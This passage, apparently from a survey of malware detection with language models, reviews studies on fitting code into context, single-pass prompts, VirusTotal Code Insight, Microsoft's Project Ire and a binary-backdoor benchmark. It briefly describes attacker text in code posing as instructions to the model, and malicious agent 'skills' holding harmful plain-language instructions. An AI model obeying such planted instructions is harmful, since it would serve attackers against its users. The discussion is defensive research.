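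The result for slices is an upper limit on what selection can achieve, because people who already knew where the malicious code was cut the slices by hand. A working system has to find that code itself. The pilot also had no benign projects, so a model that called everything malicious would have had a perfect score.

Zhao and colleagues later tested the finished system, which cuts its slices automatically, on a collection that included benign projects. They compared it with a version that sent the model whole suspicious files, one at a time. On 3,188 malicious Python packages, recall was 96.9% with slices and 91.2% with whole files, a difference of about 180 packages. In the other four languages, recall was 2.0 to 4.0 points lower with whole files. Most of the whole files fit in the context window, so the extra misses suggest that the surrounding code distracted the model.

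*MalCVE* (Cristea, Molnes and Li, 2025) reports similar difficulties with Java programs but gives no figures for them. Cristea and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google for verdicts on 3,839 decompiled Java archives. Large archives were too long for some models, including GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, which have million-token windows, accepted them but sometimes struggled to analyse large benign programs. Cristea and colleagues add that newer models might not have this problem. Chawla and Prasad call a model's neglect of part of a long input "lost-in-the-middle", but did not measure how often it happened.

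All this evidence comes from models that are one or two years old. It supports caution about filling the context window just because a program fits. A team can cheaply test whether this applies to its chosen model by giving it the same programs in full and in reduced form.

### Truncating

The simplest way to make a program fit is to cut it off at the token limit. Decompilers usually print functions in order of address, which depends on how the compiler arranged the file, so truncation may remove the ransomware routine as easily as a library. An attacker who expects truncation could put a lot of harmless code at the front.

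Cristea and colleagues name truncated input as a likely cause of wrong verdicts on large files. The error is hard to notice because the model returns a normal answer and explanation, and often nothing in its input shows that code is missing. A system that truncates should at least record how much it removed, and it should avoid reporting "benign" based on a fragment.

Splitting the program into pieces and requesting a verdict on each one lets the model see all the code. However, the evidence for malware may be split between two pieces that don't look suspicious alone. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of pieces if one malicious verdict is enough to flag the file. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of benign pieces, and the errors were independent, a benign program split into twenty pieces would have an 18% chance of being flagged.

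### Summarising functions, then the summaries

A more economical method has the model summarise the program in stages. It reads one function at a time and describes each in a sentence or two, then uses those descriptions to summarise each group of functions. After as many rounds as necessary, the model reads the top-level summaries and gives a verdict. Cristea and colleagues describe an earlier study by Walton and others, in which GPT-4o-mini summarised Android apps by function, then by class (a group of related functions), then by package (a group of classes). Its verdicts were right for 77% of 200 apps.

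Every stage discards detail before anyone knows whether it matters. A summary of the process-ending function shown earlier would probably omit the contents of its list, on which the verdict depends. A wrong description also carries into all later stages, where the model can no longer check it against the code.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, used a version that keeps some of the connections between functions. MalEval, their benchmark of how well models audit Android apps, prepares each app as follows.

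1. The model describes each function from its own code alone.
2. For each function it then reads the function's code again, together with the descriptions of its direct callers and of the functions it calls. From these it writes a new description of the function's role in the app.
3. It also gives each function a sensitivity score, a rough estimate of how likely the function is to take part in something security-relevant.
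4. The system ranks the functions by this score and puts the descriptions of the top 300 at most into the final prompt.

The final prompt is short, but preparing it takes a long time. An average app needed about 3,300 function descriptions in the first step and about 2,565 more in the second, nearly 5,900 in total, before the model wrote its report. With DeepSeek-R1 and sixteen parallel workers, preparation took 29 of the 31 minutes per app. The ranking also depends on the model under test, because that model assigns the scores, so a weak model may leave the decisive function out of its final prompt.

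### Keeping the functions that can run

A call graph shows which functions call which others. To use it as a filter, a system first lists the program's entry points, where the operating system can start running its code. It then keeps the entry points and every function they call, directly or through other functions, and discards the rest, which are mostly unused parts of libraries.

Android apps have many entry points, because the system calls into an app whenever something happens, such as the arrival of a text message. Zheng and colleagues found about 750 per app. Their 255 apps contained 3.8 million functions, of which about 654,000 were reachable from these entry points. Keeping only the reachable functions took less than half a minute per app and needed no language model. This still left an average of 2,565 functions per app, so they added the ranking.

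The filter misses code when the static code does not show how the program reaches it. A program can look up a function by a name it assembles while running, call an address it computes, or load additional code later. Zheng and colleagues list several of these among the limits of their graph, which also leaves out native code (machine code shipped inside the app) and JavaScript on embedded web pages. Of their 230 malicious apps, 41 were packed, so much of those apps' real code was outside the graph.

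Malware authors have reason to use indirect calls, and a filter that drops seemingly unreachable functions removes the code hidden this way without leaving any trace in the prompt. A safer rule is to keep unreachable functions that contain something unusual, such as a decryption loop, and to tell the model when the program loads code at run time.

### Slicing back from sensitive operations

Slicing starts from what a program does to the outside world. Harmful programs must send data, run a command, change files or do something similar, and they usually do so through known functions. MalTotal uses a list of 2,147 such functions built into the five languages, and a language model added 694 more from third-party libraries. A fast text search finds calls to these functions, and projects without any are not analyzed further.

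The slicer works backwards from each call and collects the code that influences it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a Python program that steals browser cookies and sends them to a fixed web address.

- The slicer starts at `requests.post`, the call that sends data to the address.
- It follows control dependencies to the `if` statement that decides whether the call runs.
- It follows data dependencies to the line that sets the web address, and to the function whose result the program sends.
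- It follows the call chain to the full body of that function, which reads the cookies, and to the line that calls it.

The slicer then drops any slice that lies entirely inside another and merges slices that share enough lines. The model receives the code that steals data together with the code that sends it out, without the rest of the project.

Cutting a program too tightly can make the verdict less accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 500 samples, comparing slices that contained only the directly relevant lines with slices that contained every involved function in full. The strict slices averaged 4,032 tokens and scored an F1 of 86.5%, while the slices with whole functions averaged 9,613 tokens and scored 94.2%. They suggest that the model needs the context missing from the strict slices, such as initial values, loop conditions and comments. Pseudo-C has no comments, so the gap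 could be smaller there.

The score rose as the slicer followed more levels of calls, up to three, and then fell from 94.2% at three levels to 92.0% at five, although the prompts were only about 11,000 tokens long. The loss came almost entirely from recall, which dropped by three percentage points. On 500 samples, that is at most fifteen files and probably fewer, so the best depth may differ for another collection or model.

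Slicing misses harmful logic that does not pass through a listed function. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the code only started PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to run a script file that contained the attack. Their system also fails to trace the code when a Python program calls a library written in C or renames a sensitive function several times before using it. It does not examine the project's dependencies, so it does not flag a harmless-looking project that installs a malicious one.

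MalTotal has so far worked on source code, and compiled programs add difficulties. Many Windows malware families look up system functions at run time from encoded names, so the pseudo-C lacks the names a slicer would look for. Data dependencies are also harder to follow when the decompiler infers types incorrectly.

### Summaries against raw code

Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of input on the same Android apps: the summaries described above, decompiled code selected with the same ranking and neighbouring functions, and slices that an earlier tool, LAMD, automatically traced back from sensitive functions. The results for summaries are identical to those of DeepSeek-R1 in the main test, so the comparison appears to cover only that model.

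| Input | Average tokens | Selected items that reached the model | Benign apps cleared | Malicious apps confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 18,697 | 100% | 60% | 96.0% |
| Decompiled code | 52,158 | 28% | 96% | 89.5% |
| Automatic slices | 50,650 | 73% | too few apps | 71.4% |

Summaries were also best for identifying the malware behaviours described in expert reports, with an F1 of 61.3%, compared with 54.4% for decompiled code and 37.8% for slices. Zheng and colleagues conclude that summaries offer the best balance of length and coverage for their benchmark.

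However, the model cleared far more of the 25 benign apps when given decompiled code, about 24 (96%) against 15 (60%). It also confirmed about fifteen fewer of the 230 malicious apps. Some of this could come from the model seeing less and therefore finding less to flag. But the share of apps it flagged fell by 36 points among the benign apps and by less than 7 among the malicious ones, so it also seems to have separated the two groups better. With only 25 benign apps, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

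A likely reason is that a summary makes a function's behavior sound suspicious by leaving out the ordinary details that the code shows. Ranking functions by sensitivity strengthens this effect. In a harmless backup program, the top 300 functions read files, encrypt them and send them over the network, while the functions that display the settings window rank lower. Any method that selects suspicious-looking code gives the model a biased sample of a benign program.

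The 100% figure for summaries covers only the items selected for the prompt, at most 300, while the average app had 2,565 reachable functions. The summaries therefore covered about 12% of those functions. With decompiled code, 28% of 300 is about 85 functions, or about 3% of the reachable total.

The balance may be different for a current model. If 52,158 tokens held 28% of the selected code, all of it would take about 184,000 tokens, less than a fifth of a one-million-token window. A model could then have the detail of the code and the coverage of the summaries in one prompt. The earlier results leave open whether it would use that many tokens well, and Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

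The slices did worst partly because of the tool, LAMD, which needs an app to have at least one sensitive call and an analysis program to run successfully on it. That program fails on some apps, and too few benign apps met both conditions to give a figure. Zheng and colleagues also think LAMD missed malicious logic away from the sensitive functions. Their result and the strong one for MalTotal's slices come from different tools, languages and models, so neither is enough to tell how well slicing would work on Windows programs.

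In another test, Zheng and colleagues gave seven models summaries of functions without information about callers and called functions. Every model then cleared fewer benign apps, though only by one to three apps each. The rate fell from 88% to 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 60% to 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 47.8% to 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models confirmed malicious apps at nearly the same rate as before.

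All seven models also became worse at finding the evidence that experts had reported. Their scores fell by up to a quarter, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropping from 30.0% to 22.5%. DeepSeek-R1 more often cited functions that were not in its input. A function that reads contacts looks much the same in a messaging app and in spyware, and the functions around it help to tell them apart. A team should therefore keep the links between the remaining functions, whatever method it uses to shorten a program.

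### Oversized files and biased tests

Many studies leave out files that are too long for the model. Chawla and Prasad started from 428 malicious and 991 benign Windows programs, but could give each model only those whose pseudo-C fitted its context limit, so the models judged different sets of files.

| Model | Malicious files judged | Benign files judged | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 355 | 364 | 49% |
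| Llama 3.3 70B | 240 | 330 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 240 | 308 | 44% |
| Codestral | 234 | 169 | 58% |

Excluding programs that don't fit in the context window distorts such a test. The results describe small programs, but a team will also meet large ones. Benign files were excluded more often than malicious ones: Gemini judged 83% of the malware but only 37% of the benign software. The test therefore contained few large commercial programs, whose updaters, licence checks and network code make them among the most likely to cause false alarms. The models are also hard to compare because Codestral judged 403 files and Gemini 719, with different shares of malware, which affects precision and accuracy even if two models are equally good. When Chawla and Prasad later trained Gemini further on examples, they used the 100 smallest files of each class, which again favours short programs.

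Zheng and colleagues also left out oversized apps when they built their benchmark, so its average of 2,565 reachable functions understates how many a system would have to handle in practice.

In practice a team cannot drop the long files, and an attacker can make a file long on purpose by adding harmless code. A test should therefore count every file the system could not process as having no verdict, as it would for a refusal by a content filter. In the pilot by Zhao and colleagues, the model found 95% of the malicious repositories that fitted into its window, but 71% of all the malicious repositories.

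## Asking for a verdict in one pass

Once a program's code fits into a prompt, whole or shortened, a model can give a verdict in a single pass. The call takes seconds and needs no tool except the decompiler, so it suits services that receive millions of files, but the model has to base its verdict on the prompt alone.

### What the prompt contains

A prompt for a single-pass verdict usually contains a role for the model (such as malware analyst), instructions on what to examine, the code, and a format for the answer. The format is often JSON, which has named fields that other software can read. Published prompts differ most in the answers they allow. Chawla and Prasad asked for a one-word answer about a Windows program, and Cristea and colleagues asked for a full report on a Java archive. He, She and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Code LLMs for Android Malware Analysis*, had models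 score Android functions one at a time.

| | Windows programs | Java archives | Android functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed answers | true or false | benign, suspicious or malicious | a score from 0 to 10 |
| Other output | none | confidence score, reasons, summary, list of operations, web addresses and files involved | summary and a suggested name for the function |
| Guidance | look for suspicious functions and known patterns | do not rely on obfuscation alone | a meaning for each range of scores |

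He and colleagues also put the code between a pair of markers that separate it from the instructions. This is a sensible precaution because an attacker writes the text inside the program and may include sentences that look like instructions. The markers make confusion less likely but do not rule it out.

The wording of the guidance matters, as Efe and Raina's list of typical malware signs showed. Chawla and Prasad told their models to look for "suspicious functions, API calls, or patterns", which many benign programs also contain. Cristea and colleagues warned their models not to judge code by obfuscation alone, which is a known cause of false alarms.

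Requiring a strict answer format also causes failures. Cristea and colleagues dropped one provider's models because their answers did not follow the required structure. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of the 73,150 responses in its larger experiment were lost to time-outs, wrong formatting and other errors. When a response fails, a system should record no verdict and ask again, as it should when a content filter refuses the request.

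### Reasoning before the answer

Each token of an answer depends only on the text before it, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot change it. In the example output that Cristea and colleagues give, the verdict is the first field and the reasons come later. Chawla and Prasad listed several steps of analysis but told the model to start directly with the output, so it could not write the steps down first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of their four models, reasons internally before it answers, whereas Llama 3.3 and Codestral do not. That may explain part of Gemini's lead in their results.

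Asking a model to write out its reasoning does not reliably improve its verdicts, at least with small models. Ryan and colleagues compared five ways of prompting GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and twelve open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The models judged one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 benign packages from PyPI, the public repository of Python software.

| Prompt | What the model does | Mean F1 |
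|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | answers directly, without examples | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | explores several lines of reasoning and abandons weak ones | 0.67 |
| Chain of thought | writes out its reasoning, then answers | 0.58 |
| Self-consistency | reasons several times, and the most frequent answer counts | 0.58 |
| Few-shot | reads worked examples, then answers | 0.23 |

These averages hide opposite effects in individual models. Ryan and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, Phi-4 rose from 0.15 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.82 with tree of thoughts, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 1.00 to 0.15. With worked examples in the prompt, eleven of the thirteen models scored between 0.14 and 0.22. A model that flagged every file would score about 0.18 on 10 malicious and 93 benign files, so these models had almost stopped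 distinguishing the two. GPT-4.1 scored at least 0.95 with every prompt, which suggests that stronger models depend less on the wording of the prompt.

Nine of the models exceeded 0.90 in their best setting. These scores are inflated because Ryan and colleagues picked the best of up to fifteen settings using the same 103 files they scored the models on. A team should choose its prompt on one set of files and measure its errors on another.

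### Repeated runs and undecided answers

Running the same prompt several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. Suppose a model judges a file correctly in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, the majority of three is correct 89.6% of the time. For a file that the model judges correctly in 40% of runs, the majority is correct 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model give its usual answer more often, whether or not that answer is right.

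The results of Ryan and colleagues fit this, though they tested few files. At temperature 1, where runs differ, the average score was 0.67 with voting and 0.56 with a single chain of thought. At temperature 0, where runs are nearly identical, voting scored 0.52 and the single chain 0.62. Voting also lets an operator adjust the threshold for an alarm, for example by requiring all five runs to agree.

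A model can also write a confidence score, as Cristea and colleagues required, or a score from 0 to 10. This number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it needs checking against labelled files. To test whether the scores were stable, He and colleagues had each model score a function from its code and again from the model's own summary and suggested name. The models, which dated from 2021 to 2023, had limited ability to recognise malicious functions.

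A third answer lets the model avoid guessing, but the prompt has to define it. "Suspicious" may mean that the program belongs to a grey class such as adware, or that the model could not see enough of the code, and an analyst would handle the two cases differently. It is more useful to have the model answer "undecided" and name the missing evidence, such as an encrypted list or a function the prompt left out. The tester must then report how often the model was undecided, since a system can reach almost any accuracy by declining the hard files. Chawla and Prasad offered no third answer, and Cristea and colleagues do not say how they counted "suspicious".

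### VirusTotal's Code Insight, 2023 to 2026

VirusTotal (2023) introduced Code Insight, an early large deployment, in April 2023. It ran Sec-PaLM, a security model on Google's cloud service, on some of the PowerShell scripts that users uploaded, skipping very large files and those similar to files it had already processed. The model received no antivirus results and wrote a description of the code. In one example, it described a password-stealing script that no antivirus product had detected, and in another it correctly identified an installer as harmless after nine products had flagged it. VirusTotal warned that the model would make errors of judgement and that attackers would adapt, and it wanted an analyst to interpret each description.

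*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes the extension to compiled programs for Apple's macOS and iOS. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day, so sending every program's full decompiled code to a model would be too slow and expensive. The system extracts the entry points, the main imported and exported functions, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions. One model call then produces the report, whatever the program's size.

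VirusTotal ran Code Insight on all 9,981 Apple programs that it saw for the first time on 18 October 2025. Code Insight flagged 164 of them as malicious, while 67 were flagged by at least one antivirus engine. Manual review showed that 30 of the 67 were false positives from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. Another three were harmless programs that ClamAV had flagged because they came from unofficial software markets.

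Code Insight had cleared all 33 of these files, so it and the engines both flagged 34 files at most. At least 130 of its 164 detections were therefore files that no engine flagged, although Quintero and colleagues report nearly 100. Many were licence-key generators, adware or game cheats. Manual analysis confirmed that some were malware, including a program that downloaded and ran a script and then sent out local data. No engine flagged that program on the first day, but eleven did by 28 October.

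Quintero and colleagues do not count the wrong verdicts. Even if all 164 detections were false alarms, they would amount to about 1.6% of the day's files. There is no comparable limit on the number of malicious files that Code Insight missed.

Code Insight now covers many more kinds of file. Google Threat Intelligence's *November 3rd, 2025* (2025), a page of release notes, describes a service that explains code in plain language. VirusTotal's plugin for IDA Pro uses it to summarise functions. In February 2026 VirusTotal added "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent, and Gemini 3 Flash reads each package whole. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced in June that a partner company's AI engine would label extensions for a popular code editor benign, suspicious or malicious. By October, according to VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026),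 the company had studied 35,878 skills and found 6,637 malicious. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful plain-language instructions to the agent.

### Four models on decompiled Windows programs

VirusTotal's reports describe a working service but give no error rates. Chawla and Prasad (January 2026) measured error rates for the basic procedure. They used Windows programs that users had uploaded to VirusTotal by 2017, and gave each model the pseudo-C with the results of a conventional static analysis. Every malicious file was a backdoor. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each judged only the files that fitted its context window.

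The false positive rates below are calculated from the published counts. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer.

| Model | Malware found | Benign files wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 264 of 355 (74.4%) | 52 of 364 (14.3%) | 80.1% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 177 of 240 (73.8%) | 144 of 308 (46.8%) | 62.2% | 56.2% |
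| Codestral | 169 of 234 (72.2%) | 104 of 169 (61.5%) | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 of 240 (85.0%) | 260 of 330 (78.8%) | 48.1% | 57.9% |

All four models found between 72% and 85% of the malware, so the large differences in accuracy come from the benign files. Llama flagged almost four in five of them, which made it less accurate than calling every file benign. Codestral was exactly as accurate as always answering "malicious". Only Gemini clearly separated the two classes, but it still flagged one benign program in seven and missed a quarter of the backdoors.

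A conventional classifier did far better on these files. Chawla and Prasad trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on static features of 1,200 of the 2017 programs. It classified 98.5% of its test files correctly and missed no malware.

### Tuning, and two versions of one result

Chawla and Prasad then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 100 smallest files of each class from 2017 and tested it on 148 newer files. The 120 malicious files, submitted to MalwareBazaar in 2025, came from 49 families. The 28 benign files were drivers and low-level utilities, which they chose because such programs work closely with the operating system, as much malware does.

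| System | Malware found, of 120 | Benign files wrongly flagged, of 28 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 4 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 101 | 6 | 83.1% |
| XGBoost, from the published counts | 106 | 4 | 87.8% |
| XGBoost, from the published percentages | 106 | 24 | 74.3% |
| "Malicious" for every file | 120 | 28 | 81.1% |

Tuning raised accuracy from 64.2% to 83.1% (Chawla and Prasad print 83.2%). The tuned model detected 30 more malicious files but raised two more false alarms. Four in five of the files were malicious, so a program that always answered "malicious" would have been right on only three fewer files than the tuned model. Recall and the false positive rate are more informative. Recall rose from 59% to 84% and the false positive rate from 14% to 21%, although 28 benign files are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

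Chawla and Prasad conclude that the tuned model overtook XGBoost, whose accuracy they put at about 74%. But their table of counts for XGBoost lists 106 malicious and 24 benign files judged correctly, 4 false alarms and 14 misses, which makes 130 of 148 correct, or 87.8%. All the published percentages for XGBoost match if the 24 and the 4 are swapped, meaning it cleared only 4 benign files and wrongly flagged 24. One of the two tables must be wrong. The tables of counts for 2017 and 2025 list their columns in different orders, which would make it easy to swap the two numbers by mistake.

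It is unclear from the paper whether the counts or the percentages are correct. If the counts are correct, XGBoost found five more malicious files than the tuned model and raised two fewer false alarms, which reverses the headline comparison. If the percentages are correct, XGBoost flagged 86% of the benign files and 88% of the malicious ones, so it barely distinguished them. That is possible, because its training files were ordinary user software from 2017 and the benign test files were drivers. Until the raw results are available, the study is not evidence that a tuned language model beats a conventional classifier on new malware.

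### Decompiled Java and Python source

Java programs are easier to recover than Windows programs because a compiled Java file usually keeps the names of its classes and methods. Cristea and colleagues used two free decompilers, CFR and, where it failed, Procyon, which both produce Java rather than pseudo-C. Their own small tool then worked out strings hidden in the malware. In one file, the method name `findClass` was scattered among dozens of letters M, which the malware removed as it ran.

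The models, which included inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the right verdict on 97% of the 3,839 files. Individual models ranged from 88% to 100%. However, the test appears to have contained only malware, since Cristea and colleagues call it "single-class" and drew the files from a collection of malware that exploits known flaws. The 97% is therefore recall, and a program that always answered "malicious" would have scored 100%. The test gives no false positive rate, so it cannot show that Java's readability reduces false alarms, the main weakness on Windows programs.

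The Python study does include benign files, and its models read the original source code. They found at least half of the malicious files in 98.4% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, but in 51% of the combinations, more than half of the flagged files were benign. These false alarms occurred even though the code was readable and the programs were short. Half of the malicious packages had 36 lines or fewer, and no benign package had more than 260.

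Ryan and colleagues tested flagging a package separately from naming what is malicious in it. For the second task they used 370 malicious packages in which earlier researchers had marked the harmful lines with 47 types of indicator, such as running a shell command or sending data out. The average F1 was 0.48 for the individual types and 0.69 for the seven broad categories they fall into. The models found 41% of the indicators present, and 70% of those they named were correct. Of the 50,892 usable responses, 92.2% named at least one correct indicator, but 135 named exactly the right set.

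These scores partly understate the models' ability. The most common indicator was a suspicious author, which is recognisable only with knowledge of the author's history, and spotting a name that imitates a popular package requires a list of popular packages. Some labels were also wrong. In one package, the labels marked a remote-control command that the programmer had disabled, while the model pointed to a command that would run. Still, a correct verdict evidently does not guarantee a correct explanation. Ryan and colleagues recommend using such models to flag packages for human review but not to explain what a package does.

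### Errors that recur

Many false alarms start from a function or a name that malware often uses. Ryan and colleagues found that models treated `requests.get`, which downloads from the web, or a standard installation file as signs of an attack, whatever the surrounding code did. When a model classified a package as downloading and running a harmful program, it was right 16% of the time. Names also affect verdicts. When He and colleagues replaced the meaningless function names in decompiled Android code with names suggested by a model, the models' scores separated malicious from benign functions better. Misleading names could presumably make this separation worse, and malware authors control any names that survive compilation.

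A model may also read the code correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Code Insight flagged a component of Hopper, a commercial disassembler, that lets AI agents operate the program. It accurately described the persistent connection and the command handlers but mistook them for a channel for controlling malware. A prompt might reduce such errors by requiring the model to name an ordinary program that would contain the same code and give evidence that rules that program out, though none of these studies tested this.

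The malware that models miss often spreads its behaviour over several places in the code. In the Python study, models found 71% of the shell commands, which a single line can reveal. They found only 35% of the cases in which a package sent data out, where a reader has to connect the code that collects the data with the address that receives it. They found 23% of the payloads that wait for a condition before running. The gap should be wider in pseudo-C, where a program may collect data in one unnamed function and send it from another. The average score for naming indicators also fell with length, from 0.49 in medium-sized packages to 0.38 in those with more than 34 lines.

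Results also tend to be worse on newer malware. Untuned Gemini 2.5 Pro found 74.4% of the 2017 backdoors but only 59.2% of the 2025 malware, with a false positive rate of 14.3% on both sets. Age may not be the only cause, because the newer set contained many other kinds of malware, the most common being the password stealer LummaStealer. Chawla and Prasad also write that the tuned model did worse on newer malware, but they give no result for it on the 2017 files.

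As with WannaCry, published descriptions may make old malware easier for models to recognise. The files that Cristea and colleagues tested exploit three Java flaws from 2012 and 2013. They think the files were probably not in the models' training data, since the collection is behind a login and holds only compiled programs. But the public description of one of the flaws explains the attack method by method and names two of the files that attackers used. To find out how a model will handle new malware, a team should test it on files that first appeared after the model's training data ends.

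## Letting a model investigate with reverse-engineering tools

For a single-pass verdict, someone has to choose the model's input before anyone knows which parts of the program matter. An agent can use each result to decide what to read next.

### One function at a time

Suppose an agent has to judge the Windows program that contains `FUN_00401a30`, the process-ending function shown earlier. A typical investigation would go as follows.

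1. The agent starts with triage. Tools report the file type, any digital signature, the readable strings and the imported Windows functions, which include `TerminateProcess`.
2. A disassembler produces the call graph, which shows that only `FUN_00401a30` calls `TerminateProcess`.
3. The agent chooses that function and requests its pseudo-C.
4. It notes that the function ends every process named in a list at address 00406020, and that it does not yet know what the list contains.
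5. It follows this reference and requests the data at that address.
6. It opens the function that calls `FUN_00401a30` to see what the program does once the processes have ended, and continues from there.
7. When its notes support an answer, or its budget runs out, it writes a verdict with reasons.

Program size matters much less when an agent opens only some of the functions. Decompiling a program with 3,000 functions of 400 tokens each would produce 1.2 million tokens of pseudo-C, too many for GPT-6 Astra's context window. An agent that opened fifty of those functions would read 20,000 tokens of code.

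But earlier results stay in the context, so a long investigation can fill the window too. The surrounding software then usually replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that such summaries can leave out details. In malware analysis, the lost detail might be an address that the agent still had to look up. OpenAI's coding agent Codex offers an experimental alternative, in which GPT-6 Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier context.

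The main risk is that the verdict does not account for functions the agent never opens. This matters less for a "malicious" verdict, because a single function that encrypts every document and demands payment can be enough to justify it. A "benign" verdict covers the whole program, and the agent in this example would have read less than 2% of its functions. An attacker can also influence which functions the agent opens. If the program assembles the name `TerminateProcess` only at run time, the import list does not show it, and the agent loses the clue that started this investigation. A system should therefore attach the list of opened functions to every "benign" verdict, so that a reviewer can see, for example, that the agent never looked at the code that handles network messages.

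### Project Ire

In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype that reverse engineers a file without any information about its origin. After triage, the analysis frameworks angr and Ghidra reconstruct the program's control flow graph, a map of the order in which its pieces of code can run. This graph is the core of Ire's memory of the program and guides the rest of the analysis. A language model then calls tools as it works through the functions and summarises the important ones. The tools include several decompilers, a search of technical documentation and sandboxes that analyse memory.

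Ire records every result in a log called the chain of evidence, which shows how it reached its conclusion. Security teams can use the log to review a verdict, and developers can use it to find where a wrong one began. Ire can also call a validator, a tool that checks the claims in its report against the chain of evidence and draws on statements by the project's own reverse engineers. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, describes the aim as proving what the evidence allows, marking what is only suspicious and claiming nothing more. The final verdict is either malicious or benign.

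Microsoft published two of Ire's reports, one of them on a rootkit, which is malware that hides deep in the operating system. The report describes a function that ends threads and looks for the Windows program Explorer, another that makes web requests, and one that overwrites the start of a process so that it jumps to other code. The overwriting is strong evidence of malware, which often injects code into other programs this way. Many harmless programs make web requests, so that function is weak evidence, and the report mentions remote control only as a possible use. Microsoft's summary nevertheless lists "web-based command and control" among the features that Ire identified.

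The functions in this report have names such as `PatchProcessEntryPointWithHook_12b5c`. Ire apparently invented these names, since compiled drivers seldom keep them. The names help a reviewer, but they also carry an interpretation into every later step. He et al. found that names suggested by a model change its scores.

The other report covers the tool that ends security products, where Ire based its verdict on the list of process names. Ire also found a function that checks a global variable and, if the check fails, triggers two software interrupts, which are instructions that hand control to the operating system. It interpreted this as a defence against debugging. The validator flagged that claim as unsupported, and the published report includes it but marks it as not fully validated. Microsoft later fixed the cause of the unsupported claim by updating the decompiler's rules. One of the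 interrupts, number 0x29, is the standard way for a Windows program to stop itself when it detects corrupted memory, so the function was probably ordinary code that the compiler had added.

This mistake did not affect the verdict, because the process-ending code was evidence enough. In a less clear file, it could have. Quarkslab's agents, for example, mistook legitimate protection for spyware. The validator can catch claims that the evidence does not support, but it cannot detect that Ire never examined a function.

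Microsoft reported two tests of Ire.

| Files | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers use to get past security controls. The benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of all the drivers correctly, but the test was probably easier than real work. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the malicious drivers, and the drivers in Windows Update are more uniform than the benign files in an analyst's queue.

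Ire was also tested on files that Microsoft's other tools had left undecided and that were awaiting expert review. These files were newer than the models' training data. Ire still flagged few benign files, but it found only about a quarter of the malware. Its "malicious" verdicts were useful, partly because malware was common among these files, but it missed so much that analysts would still have had to examine every file it cleared. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the drop in recall came from harder files and how much from the models' unfamiliarity with them.

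Microsoft also reports that Ire was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to write a conviction case for a particular piece of malware from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled group that stays in its targets' networks for long periods. A conviction case is a detection strong enough to justify blocking a file automatically, and Microsoft Defender now blocks the malware. This example shows that an agent's evidence can meet that standard, but not how often it does.

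Little later information is available. As of August 2026, Microsoft's project page referred to conviction cases in the plural, and Microsoft announced there that Ire would ship inside Defender as Binary Analyzer. The page repeated the precision and recall from the driver test but omitted the results on the harder files.

### Backdoors hidden in server programs

Ire's tests used whole files that were either malicious or benign. BinaryAudit, the benchmark by Grabowski and colleagues, tests whether an agent can find a few malicious lines in an otherwise legitimate program. They worked with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. The team added backdoors by hand to four open-source programs:

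- lighttpd, a web server;
- dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses and looks up domain names;
- Dropbear, a server for remote logins;
- Sozu, a load balancer written in Rust.

The agents received the compiled programs along with Ghidra, Radare2 and other free tools. In most tasks, an agent had to report whether the program contained a backdoor and give the address of the function that held it, so it got no credit for just guessing "yes". In a few tasks, it received three versions of a program and had to identify the altered ones, as a customer of a compromised software supplier might. These tasks were no easier than the others, though Grabowski and colleagues had expected them to be. Other tasks used clean programs to measure false alarms.

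The backdoors were short and not heavily disguised, and a skilled human could have found them fairly easily. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. On the clean programs, the models 28% of the time reported problems that did not exist. Grabowski and colleagues think practical malware detection needs a false positive rate below 0.001%.

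Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists 33 tasks and 26 models. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Without the highest setting, it found 9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but wrongly flagged clean programs 17% of the time.

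The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the test is small. If a third of the 33 tasks used clean programs, eleven correct answers would be compatible with an actual false positive rate as high as about 24%. The models named here also date from early 2026 or earlier.

### A shell call traced, and one explained away

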